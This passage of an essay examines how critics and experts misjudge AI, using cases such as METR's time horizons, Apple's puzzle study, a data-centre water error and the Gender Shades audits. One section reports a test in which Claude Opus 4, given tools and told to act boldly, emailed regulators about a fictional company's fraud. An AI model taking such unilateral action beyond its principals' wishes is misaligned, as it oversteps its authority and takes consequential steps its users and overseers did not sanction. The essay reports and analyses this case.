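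The farmers came to distrust the scientists partly because the scientists had sounded so certain. *The science of the lambs* (Collins and Pinch, 2014) opens with a remark by a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

Collins and Evans saw the farmers as contributory experts in sheep farming, and thought the scientists needed interactional expertise to understand what the farmers were telling them. An AI company can be in the same position as the scientists. Suppose it tests how its chatbot responds to people in despair by sending it single, explicit messages. A volunteer on a crisis line might point out that callers often talk about something else for half an hour before they mention their despair. She can see that the test leaves out the hardest cases without knowing anything about machine learning, but the company has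 to understand enough about her work to realise that she is right.

People can experience a problem without knowing its cause. Collins and Evans use the parents who blamed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for their children's autism to mark the lower limit of expertise. These parents knew more than anyone about their own children and had a lot at stake, but watching symptoms appear after an injection can't show that the injection caused them. Similarly, a user whose AI assistant suddenly starts giving worse answers can report what changed and when, but would need other evidence to say that the company secretly swapped the model.

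### Choosing between disputing experts

Most people who read about a dispute over AI can't judge its technical part. Ballantyne admits that his remedy, working with experts from other fields, has the same problem, because someone working outside their field may not be able to tell whether a collaborator is competent. He refers readers to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts.

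The most obvious evidence for choosing between experts is the argument itself. A layperson who doesn't understand the technical premises can often still see whether one expert keeps answering objections while the other changes the subject. Goldman thought this could be a sign of better knowledge, but only an indirect one, since some people are just quicker or more practised at debate. The social scientists who marked Collins's test had the full answers and still couldn't rank them. Judging by the argument also fails when one side can't reveal its evidence, as when Toby Ord challenged METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress.

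A layperson can also count how many other experts agree with each side, but the count matters only if those experts have thought about the question separately. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an expert is four times as likely to call a model safe if it is safe than if it isn't. One endorsement raises the odds that the model is safe to 4 to 1, and a second, independent endorsement raises them to 16 to 1. If the second expert only repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, no matter how many others do the same. Many AI safety specialists have trained in the same few places, read the same reports and taken money from the same donors, so ten signatures may be much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

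Degrees, prizes and other experts' opinions of the two sides are a third kind of evidence. They are most useful in old fields with agreed standards, and frontier AI evaluation has hardly any such standards. Degrees and prizes also mislead when they were earned in a different subject, as Pauling's were. And if Smith is right about experts who promote each other, a long list of admirers may show only that someone belongs to such a group.

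Goldman's fourth suggestion is to look for interests and biases. If one expert would gain money or status from a particular answer and the other would not, a layperson has some reason to trust the second more. In disputes about AI, though, both sides usually have something to gain. A company's researcher may own shares in it, and a critic may have a newsletter to sell or donors who expect alarm. An interest also doesn't make a claim false, and a whole field can share a bias, which comparing its members won't reveal.

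The last kind of evidence is the experts' past record, which Goldman thought might be the best of all. A layperson who can't check the calculations behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. Readers can check some predictions about AI in the same way, such as a critic's claim that the next model will pass a certain test or that a company will miss a deadline it has announced. But experts often make predictions too vague to be proved wrong, and those who make many can advertise only the ones that came true. A good record of predicting test scores may also be weak evidence of good judgement about catastrophic risk, where no record exists because the event has never happened.

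## How do confident outsiders get technical questions wrong, and what prevents it?

Readers who can't check a technical argument often go by how sure the speaker sounds, and research on public attitudes to science suggests that this can mislead them badly. *Knowledge Overconfidence Is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (2022), by Light, Fernbach and colleagues, reports five studies of people's views on subjects including vaccines, genetically modified food and nuclear power. The studies compared how strongly participants rejected the scientific consensus with how they rated their own understanding of the subject and how they scored on a true-or-false science quiz. On the whole, the strongest opponents scored lowest on the quiz and rated their own understanding highest.

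People might boast in a survey without believing what they say, so the researchers also let participants bet on scoring above average. Strong opponents bet more readily and won less, which suggests that their confidence was real. But the studies show a correlation and don't establish whether overconfidence makes people reject science. The pattern was also weaker for politically divisive subjects such as climate change.

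Other surveys have found different patterns. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* finds high confidence among people with extreme attitudes, whether or not their knowledge justifies it. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, a survey on GM food and global warming, found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists on both subjects. These results may be compatible. If confidence is high at both extremes and most people in a sample lean towards the scientists' view, confidence will appear to rise with agreement, even though a small group of firm opponents is just as confident.

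These researchers surveyed the public, not professional critics, and frontier AI has far fewer settled answers than vaccine science. But critics can also overestimate their understanding, and some well-known mistakes about AI show which details they need to check.

### Claude and the invented drug company

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card that described some alarming behaviour. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional pharmaceutical company. Testers gave it tools for sending email and running commands and told it to act boldly in line with its values. When the model found evidence that the company had falsified a clinical trial, it emailed regulators.

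Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, summarised this behaviour in a social media post that left out most of the conditions. Angry users concluded that Claude would report them to the authorities if it disapproved of what they were doing. The technology site VentureBeat called the behaviour a "feature", then added a correction explaining that Anthropic had not designed the model to do this. Bowman deleted his post and wrote that the behaviour was not a feature and could not occur in normal use, because it required unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

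The test in the system card showed what the model did with certain tools and instructions. It didn't show that the model would report ordinary users, because that would also require evidence that those users gave it similar tools and instructions. Nor did it show that the behaviour was a feature, which would require evidence that Anthropic wanted it. But outsiders don't deserve all the blame, since an insider's careless summary had started the confusion.

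Bowman's correction also went a little too far. Any business can give an AI agent an email account and tell it to take initiative, and Anthropic advised customers to be careful with such instructions. A critic could have fairly written that Claude had contacted regulators in a simulated company, and that businesses that set up agents in a similar way should know theirs might do the same.

### Litres and cubic metres in *Empire of AI*

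In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI and its industry, the journalist Karen Hao wrote about a data centre that Google planned to build in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, Chile. She said it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the roughly 88,000 people who lived there. The blogger Andy Masley challenged the comparison in November 2025. Anyone can test it with the centre's proposed maximum use of 169 litres per second:

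1. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the centre could use about 14.6 million litres a day.
2. Divided among 88,000 residents, that is about 166 litres each.
3. If the centre used a thousand times as much as the residents, each resident would use about 0.17 litres a day.

That is less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing the toilet. The factor of a thousand also suggests a unit error, because a cubic metre contains a thousand litres. Hao acknowledged that a figure for the residents' consumption was in cubic metres, not litres, and agreed to correct it. With the unit corrected, the centre's maximum use is roughly equal to the residents' use. Masley's own estimate was lower, at about a fifth of the residents' use.

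The residents had a serious complaint even without the wrong figure, because the area was in a long drought and the new data centre might have used as much water as everyone in the municipality. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed Google's permit and told the company to take climate change into account, and Google later said it would plan an air-cooled centre. But the mistake made the problem look a thousand times worse than the underlying numbers did, and gave defenders of data centres an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the argument.

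Hao could have avoided this error without knowing how data centres work, by converting the comparison into the amount that one person uses in a day. Similar conversions help with most very large or very small numbers. For example, if a company says that only 0.1 per cent of conversations with its chatbot involve a problem, and the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, then 100,000 conversations a day involve a problem.

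### Apple's unsolvable puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning" models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even when the researchers supplied the method for solving the puzzle, the models did hardly any better.

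Many commentators took the results as proof that language models can't reason. Within days Alex Lawsen, who works on AI safety grants, published a rebuttal called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as first author. It made two main objections.

The first concerned the length of the answers. Apple's researchers asked the models to write out every move, but the models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a move takes about ten tokens, a model has room for roughly 6,400 moves. A tower of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so a model has room to solve 12 discs, which need 4,095 moves, but not 13, which need 8,191. A model's failure with 15 discs, which need 32,767 moves, therefore shows nothing about whether it can reason.

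The other objection concerned a puzzle about taking pairs of people across a river. Some of the versions Apple used had no solution because the boat was too small, but the researchers marked the models wrong for not solving them.

Lawsen later said that he had written the rebuttal partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes of its own. The length limit also couldn't explain every failure, because some models had failed on towers well within it. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the study and found that models still stumbled at around eight discs, which need only 255 moves, even when allowed to work in smaller steps. But when the researchers used only solvable river puzzles, the models solved versions with more than 100 pairs.

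A narrower finding therefore held up, which is that the models of early 2025 often made mistakes when carrying out a long, exact procedure, even one they could describe correctly. This matters to anyone who wants an AI agent to complete hundreds of steps without supervision. It doesn't show that the models' reasoning was an illusion, since a person who knows how to do long division may also make a mistake on a 200-digit number.

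Apple's researchers were specialists in machine learning, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the unsolvable puzzles in their paper. They also worked for a competitor of the companies whose models they tested, which gave readers a reason to check the paper carefully. Other people settled much of the question of whether the paper was right by counting moves and checking whether the puzzles had solutions. They couldn't have settled it by looking at the researchers' qualifications or employer.

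### METR's time horizons

A correct measurement can also mislead people who misunderstand what it means. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent.

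Natural20's *The scariest chart in AI*, a newsletter article, said that Claude Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks that took experts over five hours. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. A model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable. If a business gave it five such tasks, it would complete all five only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5), assuming the results were independent.

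Natural20 also reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and was alarmed that the confidence interval stretched to 98 hours. An interval that wide mainly shows that METR couldn't measure the horizon precisely. METR had already said that the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5, which was more than 20 hours, was probably noise from limited data.

Another common mistake is to treat the length of a task as a measure of general ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) uses METR's chart as evidence that AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months, but it was the length of the tasks that had doubled. A translator who moves from ten-page to twenty-page documents isn't necessarily twice as good at translating. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares AI tests with thermometers. Each extra degree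 Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but no existing test of AI has units that always represent the same increase in ability. A steep upward curve on a chart therefore may not show how the ability itself is growing.

Some people also apply the measure to work it doesn't cover. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart to suggest AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, although its tasks come from software engineering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* raises a similar problem with other tests. It found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

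METR had been careful about this from the start. In its post announcing the time-horizon paper (2025), it wrote that AI agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as being a remote assistant, and that it was unclear how the trend related to real-world effects. By May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The newest points on the chart, which attract the most attention, are also the least certain.

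Naam compared the time horizons with how AI performs on real research work inside two companies. He estimated that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons predicted from test scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Even divided by ten, the predictions are three or four times too long.

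Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. But when he says the charts are "wrong", he means that they misrepresent real work, and he accepts that they may be right about the tests. His own figures need the same care. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Critics can quote 16 minutes to make AI look weak, and companies can quote four hours to impress investors, because the two figures use different success rates. Success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

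### How specialists misjudged the acceleration of AI research

People who study AI full time also misjudge it. In *My picture of the present in AI*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI was making engineering at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. He reasoned that engineering is only part of the work and that researchers also need computing power for experiments. *AIs will greatly change research engineering* had used much the same argument to predict that even AIs able to do eight-hour engineering tasks probably wouldn't accelerate progress dramatically.

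In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone therefore accounts for a 1.7-times speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His account of METR's expectations is second-hand, and it seems to conflict with an earlier METR note titled "Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x". But making researchers twice as productive wouldn't make the whole company progress twice as fast, so METR's staff could have believed the note and still been surprised.

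A simple model that Cotra uses shows where the forecasts may have gone wrong. In her model, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of the speed-up in labour:

- If AI makes all research labour 1.6 times as fast, algorithms improve about 1.26 times as fast (the square root of 1.6). Larger training runs also contribute to progress and haven't sped up, so overall progress increases by less, which is close to what Greenblatt expected.
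- If overall progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast, so AI must have made labour about four to nine times as productive. Cotra's rough guess is ten times, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Greenblatt may therefore have been right about how the parts fit together and wrong about how much AI was helping people work. Some of the difference may also be due to improvements in the models between April and October. Cotra points out that her figure of ten is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but METR considered those reports very weak evidence, so the match adds little support for her figure.

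METR's estimate could itself be wrong. The low end of its range, 1.3, is the top of the range Mowshowitz attributes to Greenblatt. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but other kinds of spending, such as hiring, are harder to exclude.

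The forecasters at the AI Futures Project nevertheless changed their minds quickly. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50 per cent chance that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration "very unexpected", and all of them now forecast that such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They were right to respond to strong new evidence, but they relied heavily on an assessment whose best evidence Anthropic had redacted. If METR has misread that evidence, their new forecasts will contain the same mistake.

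Several other specialists had underestimated AI earlier in the year. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that two recent models had significantly exceeded his expectations. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called the software engineering forecasts she had made only a month before much too conservative. But Naam accuses many of the same people of exaggerating what AI can do in real work, so specialists may not always expect too little. They could underestimate how well AI will do on tests and still read too much into the scores.

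### When is "you don't understand the technology" a good answer?

Since experts make these mistakes too, a company can't refute a critic by pointing out that the critic isn't an expert. The company has to identify a false statement, correct it, and show that the criticism depended on the error. When somebody told Apple's researchers that their river puzzles had no solution, that fully answered one part of their paper, whatever that person's expertise, because anyone could check it.

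A useful test is to correct the critic's mistake and see how much of the complaint is left. When people learned that reporting wrongdoing wasn't a feature of Claude, they no longer had grounds to accuse Anthropic of building a product to inform on its customers. They could still ask what happens when a company gives the model too much freedom. Correcting Hao's comparison shrank it by a factor of a thousand, but the residents of Cerrillos still had a reasonable concern about their water. A company that corrects the number and then refuses to discuss that concern is using the mistake to avoid a fair question.

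Companies also evade criticism by bringing up technical knowledge that the argument doesn't require. If a critic says that a model exceeded a published limit, the company has to show that the model stayed within the limit or that the limit didn't apply. When xAI argued that its limit on dishonesty did not cover coding models, it addressed the criticism, whether or not the exemption was convincing. Explaining how hard it is to train an honest model would not have addressed it.

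A company's reply to a critic is harder to judge when the company has kept the relevant knowledge to itself. If Anthropic told Naam that he didn't understand its research, it might well be right, but it would also be partly responsible, because he had little of its data to work with. In that situation, a company should either publish enough to correct the critic or let an independent reviewer confirm that the critic is wrong.

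Critics can be evasive as well. After making a factual error, some say their wider point still stands but don't explain why. Sometimes it does stand, as in Cerrillos. But a critic who used the wrong figure to show that a problem was urgent has to make the case for urgency again with the right one.

### How critics can catch their own mistakes

The most useful habit for critics is to separate what happened from what they think it means. METR's November assessment lists its subjective conclusions apart from its empirical findings, so a reader who distrusts its judgement that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration can still use its finding about test scores. Critics can do the same in a newspaper article or a blog post. "The model emailed a regulator in a simulated company" is an observation. "The model might do this to a customer" is an inference, and "Anthropic should not have released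 it" is a judgement that also depends on values.

Critics should also say how sure they are of each inference. Greenblatt's forecast of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 is a good example. He expected models to complete half of certain software tasks that would take a person years or decades, but to reach a 90 per cent success rate only on tasks that would take hours or days. He limited the forecast to tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Readers can find out whether he was right, and the conditions make it harder for others to turn his forecast into a claim about all work. Critics who often give probabilities can also check whether their confidence is justified. If someone makes twenty predictions with 80 per cent confidence, about four should turn out wrong, and if ten do, the critic is overconfident.

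Before publishing, a critic can ask the company to check the facts without letting it approve the article. It helps to send the exact claim and the calculation behind it, as well as the raw figures. For example, a water authority shown only its own figure may find nothing wrong with it, but it would probably notice a claim that its customers use a sixth of a litre a day. The critic should set a deadline and publish any objection that remains. If the material is too sensitive to show the company, for example because it might identify a source, an independent specialist can check the technical part instead.

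Mistakes will still get through, so critics need to correct them where readers will see them. VentureBeat put its correction in the article, next to the passage that had been wrong. Critics should also say whether the conclusion has changed. Lifland and colleagues wrote at the top of their revised forecast that they had worked quickly and might have made modelling errors, and asked readers to point them out. They added that errors were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions, a claim readers can hold them to. Cotra admitted before the end of the year that her forecasts were too low, so other people could use her mistake when they revised their own.

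Working with opponents can reveal errors that friendly reviewers miss, because people on the same side often share assumptions. A commenter in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* guessed that readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, are too pessimistic about Anthropic's leaders, while the company's employees are too optimistic. Another objected that a single scale of trust leaves out too much, since someone might trust the leaders' intentions but not their judgement. Such an exchange is most useful when both sides go on to choose a question that evidence could answer.

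The Forecasting Research Institute tried a formal version of this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither side moved much towards the other, and the researchers expected one of the best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

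That is disappointing for anyone who hopes discussion will produce agreement, but participants learned that they disagreed mainly about the longer term and that evidence from the next few years would probably not settle the dispute. Collaboration may work better on narrower questions. For example, Lawsen and Apple's researchers could have agreed in advance on a set of solvable puzzles with solutions short enough for the models to write out, and on how to interpret each result.

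### What companies should disclose

Critics can avoid many errors by being careful, but they can't check a test if the company doesn't explain how it worked. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, sets out what a developer should report. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and designed it for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Most of the standard would suit other tests as well.

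| What STREAM asks developers to explain | What a critic can then check |
|---|---|
| Which danger the test is meant to detect | Whether the test is relevant to the company's conclusion |
| How testers built and graded it | Whether the questions have answers and the marking is fair |
| Which version of the model they used, with what tools and effort | Whether the model failed because of the set-up |
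| How the model scored, over how many attempts and with what uncertainty | Whether a difference could be due to chance |
| How people did on the same test, and who they were | Whether "expert level" means a specialist with enough time or a student in a hurry |
| How the company reached its conclusion, and what result would have changed it | Whether any result could have led to a different decision |

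A developer can answer most of these questions without publishing dangerous material. It can withhold the text of a question about making a virus and still report how many questions there were, who wrote them and how well biologists answered. The last row is especially valuable because a developer can easily call any score reassuring after seeing it. If the developer stated beforehand what score would be worrying, a critic can tell whether it kept to its own rule.

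Reports on real work need similar detail. OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates and says that AI companies should have to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. To interpret a success rate of 46 per cent, readers need to know who estimated how long a person would take, how OpenAI decided whether an agent had succeeded, and which tasks researchers chose to give to agents. The rate would be too high for research as a whole if staff gave agents only the tasks they expected the agents to finish, and could be too low if staff mostly handed over work they had failed to do themselves.

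Publishing details doesn't stop people from ignoring them, but it lets others correct the resulting errors. Anthropic described the tools and instructions behind Claude's messages to regulators, and many people left them out when they retold the story. VentureBeat and others could correct it within days because the details were public. If Anthropic had reported only that the model sometimes contacted the authorities, outsiders would have had to rely on either their own fears or the company's reassurances.

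### Karnofsky's advice on early safety policies

Some developers might reply that demands like STREAM's are too much for a young field. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a similar argument about safety frameworks. He compares early frameworks to the first release of a software product, which a company improves as it learns what is wrong. Nuclear power stations and new drugs have established methods for measuring risk, but nobody can study an AI system that doesn't exist yet. He argues that if companies had to justify every threshold thoroughly before publishing a framework, the work could take decades, and the dangerous models might arrive first.

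Karnofsky therefore suggests that critics might achieve more by paying less attention to a framework's lack of rigour and more to how often the company revises it, and whether the company lists important open questions and eventually answers them. His argument deserves an answer on its merits, though he had a personal interest in how people judged these policies. He helped design Anthropic's, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company soon after the article appeared.

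He is right that vagueness in a first draft isn't proof of bad faith. Attacking every rough idea may also teach companies to wait until their lawyers have removed anything definite before they publish. His advice about open questions has worked well in practice. For example, Obsolete checked whether Anthropic had settled one when it asked what had happened to the company's promise to define its next safety level.

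Counting revisions is a poor way to measure progress, because a company can revise a policy to make it weaker. A critic who looked only at how often Anthropic updated its policy would have counted the removal of its pledge to pause as progress. Critics need to record what each revision changed, whether the company explained the change, and whether it came just before the old version would have required the company to do something burdensome.

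The case for patience also weakens as models become more capable. In 2024 companies could say that their frameworks dealt mainly with dangers from future systems. By 2026 they were releasing models that they themselves classed as highly capable at hacking, and California required the largest developers to follow their published frameworks. A company that says a model on sale today is safe should have evidence for that claim, even if its framework is still a draft. Critics can accept a rough answer about how to manage a model that is two years away, provided the answer has a date for review, but they shouldn't accept one about a model that millions of people already use.

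## Has outside criticism changed what AI companies do?

AI companies often change course after being criticised, but that doesn't prove the criticism caused the change. The company may have already planned it, or a customer or a court may have forced it. Criticism had an influence only if the company would probably not have acted without it, or would have acted much later. Nobody can observe what a company would otherwise have done, so critics who claim credit need indirect evidence, such as what the company had planned, how fast it moved, what it gave up by changing, and what similar companies that weren't criticised did.

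### The Gender Shades audits

The best-known comparison with uncriticised companies dates from 2018 and concerns much narrower systems than today's frontier models. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial products could tell the gender of people in photographs. They used portraits of members of parliament, which were better balanced by gender and skin type than earlier test sets. All three products made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 without identifying anyone, then published them with the companies' names in February 2018 in the study Gender Shades.

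*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in error rate between the group a product classified worst and the group it classified best.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
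|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |

The three companies named in Gender Shades all released new versions of their products within about seven months of receiving the results, and IBM did so in 66 days. The companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it at least affected their priorities. Amazon's product, which the study had not named, got the gender of nearly a third of darker-skinned women wrong but made no mistakes with lighter-skinned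 men.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested their products in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 55 per cent that year, the company would have improved by about 24 points without being named, as much as the companies that were. The researchers also picked the two companies deliberately rather than at random, choosing Amazon because it was promoting its software to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. The results also don't show whether the private warning, the newspaper coverage or the embarrassment of appearing beside competitors did the most good.

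### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the new study the day after it appeared. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, made four main objections:

- The researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses traits such as gender, but their paper spoke of facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person.
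- They had not said what confidence threshold they used. The software attaches a confidence score to each result, and Amazon told police to ignore matches below 99 per cent.
- They had tested an old version, which Amazon had improved in November 2018.
- Amazon's own test of the new version, on more than 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in accuracy at classifying gender.

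Facial analysis and facial recognition are different tasks, so a 31 per cent error rate at guessing gender doesn't mean that police would misidentify 31 per cent of the darker-skinned women they searched for. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, complained that nearly all the news coverage had confused the two. But the finding was about guessing gender, so the distinction doesn't rebut it.

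Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product probably had others, according to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*. That was a reasonable suspicion but not a measurement. Later that year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provided stronger evidence when it tested how well 189 algorithms could check whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST did not test Amazon's algorithm. Wood had written that customers couldn't download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's own systems.

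In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), submitted to Congress, Buolamwini also argued that software can harm people without identifying them. Software that sorts people by skin tone, for example, could help police stop them unfairly, so she wanted lawmakers to cover tools that analyze people as well as those that identify them.

The confidence threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. In its own version of the Gender Shades test, IBM counted only results with at least 99 per cent confidence, so it reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini measured. But a high threshold protects people only if customers use it. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a spokesperson for an Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition: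 "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said that it treated the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

Buolamwini criticized Amazon's own test less because Amazon had published too little about the test images for her to assess them. She also asked how many customers had moved to the new version. A group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, then accused Amazon of misrepresenting the study's technical details (Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*).

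Amazon's point about the old version matters most for judging the study's influence. If Amazon fixed the problem in November 2018, two months before the study named the company, public embarrassment from the study can't have caused that improvement. However, Gender Shades and a separate test of Rekognition by the American Civil Liberties Union had already drawn attention to the issue.

### Did the companies fix only what critics measured?

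*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named, in October 2019. The audit covered several tasks, using photographs of 80 celebrities divided equally by gender and skin tone. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups varied widely.

| Company | Gap in guessing gender | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|
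| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the gap in guessing gender, the task for which critics had named them, but had large gaps on a task that nobody had publicly tested. Clarifai still had a large gap in guessing gender. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only what the auditor measures.

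The pattern may be partly because age is harder to guess than gender. Microsoft guessed gender correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, which leaves almost no room for a gap, but it guessed age correctly only 74 per cent of the time. Clarifai had a smaller gap on age, but its guesses were poor for everyone. Even so, a customer who had read only that Microsoft had fixed its gender errors would have thought too highly of the product.

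IBM's attempt to make its systems work for a wider range of people created a new problem, because it built a dataset of faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but neither they nor the people shown had agreed to take part in facial recognition research.

A larger change came in June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon stopped police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft repeated that it would not let police use its product until a federal law regulated the technology. Civil rights groups and legislators had used Gender Shades in their campaigns, but Amazon had kept supplying police for more than two years after the paper appeared. The protests and the political attention they brought probably decided the timing.

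### Evidence from newer systems

More recent studies cover newer systems but lack a comparison group of this kind. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw that let somebody watching encrypted internet traffic guess the topic of a user's conversation with a chatbot. The researchers began privately telling 28 providers about the flaw in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to act, and others never answered despite several reminders.

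Every provider on the list received the warning, so there is no unwarned group to compare them with. But the warning very likely caused the fixes, because four companies are unlikely to have independently decided to fix the same obscure flaw within five months. Other providers ignored the warning.

Larger surveys suggest that most criticism leads to less change. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined 1,060 cases of harm from AI and found public outcry in about 9 per cent. The most common response, in 51 per cent, was a statement of apology, justification or denial from whoever was responsible. In many cases the public saw no other response.

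*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed to investors. It cites several companies that made real changes after an incident. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. In each case the pressure came from regulators, courts or the press, not from the company's own disclosures. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such pressure works.

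Publicity seems to help. Birhane and colleagues found that academic audits tended to produce the most visible changes when they named their targets and attracted journalists, activists or regulators. However, Gender Shades is one of their main examples, so this doesn't independently confirm what Raji and Buolamwini found.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

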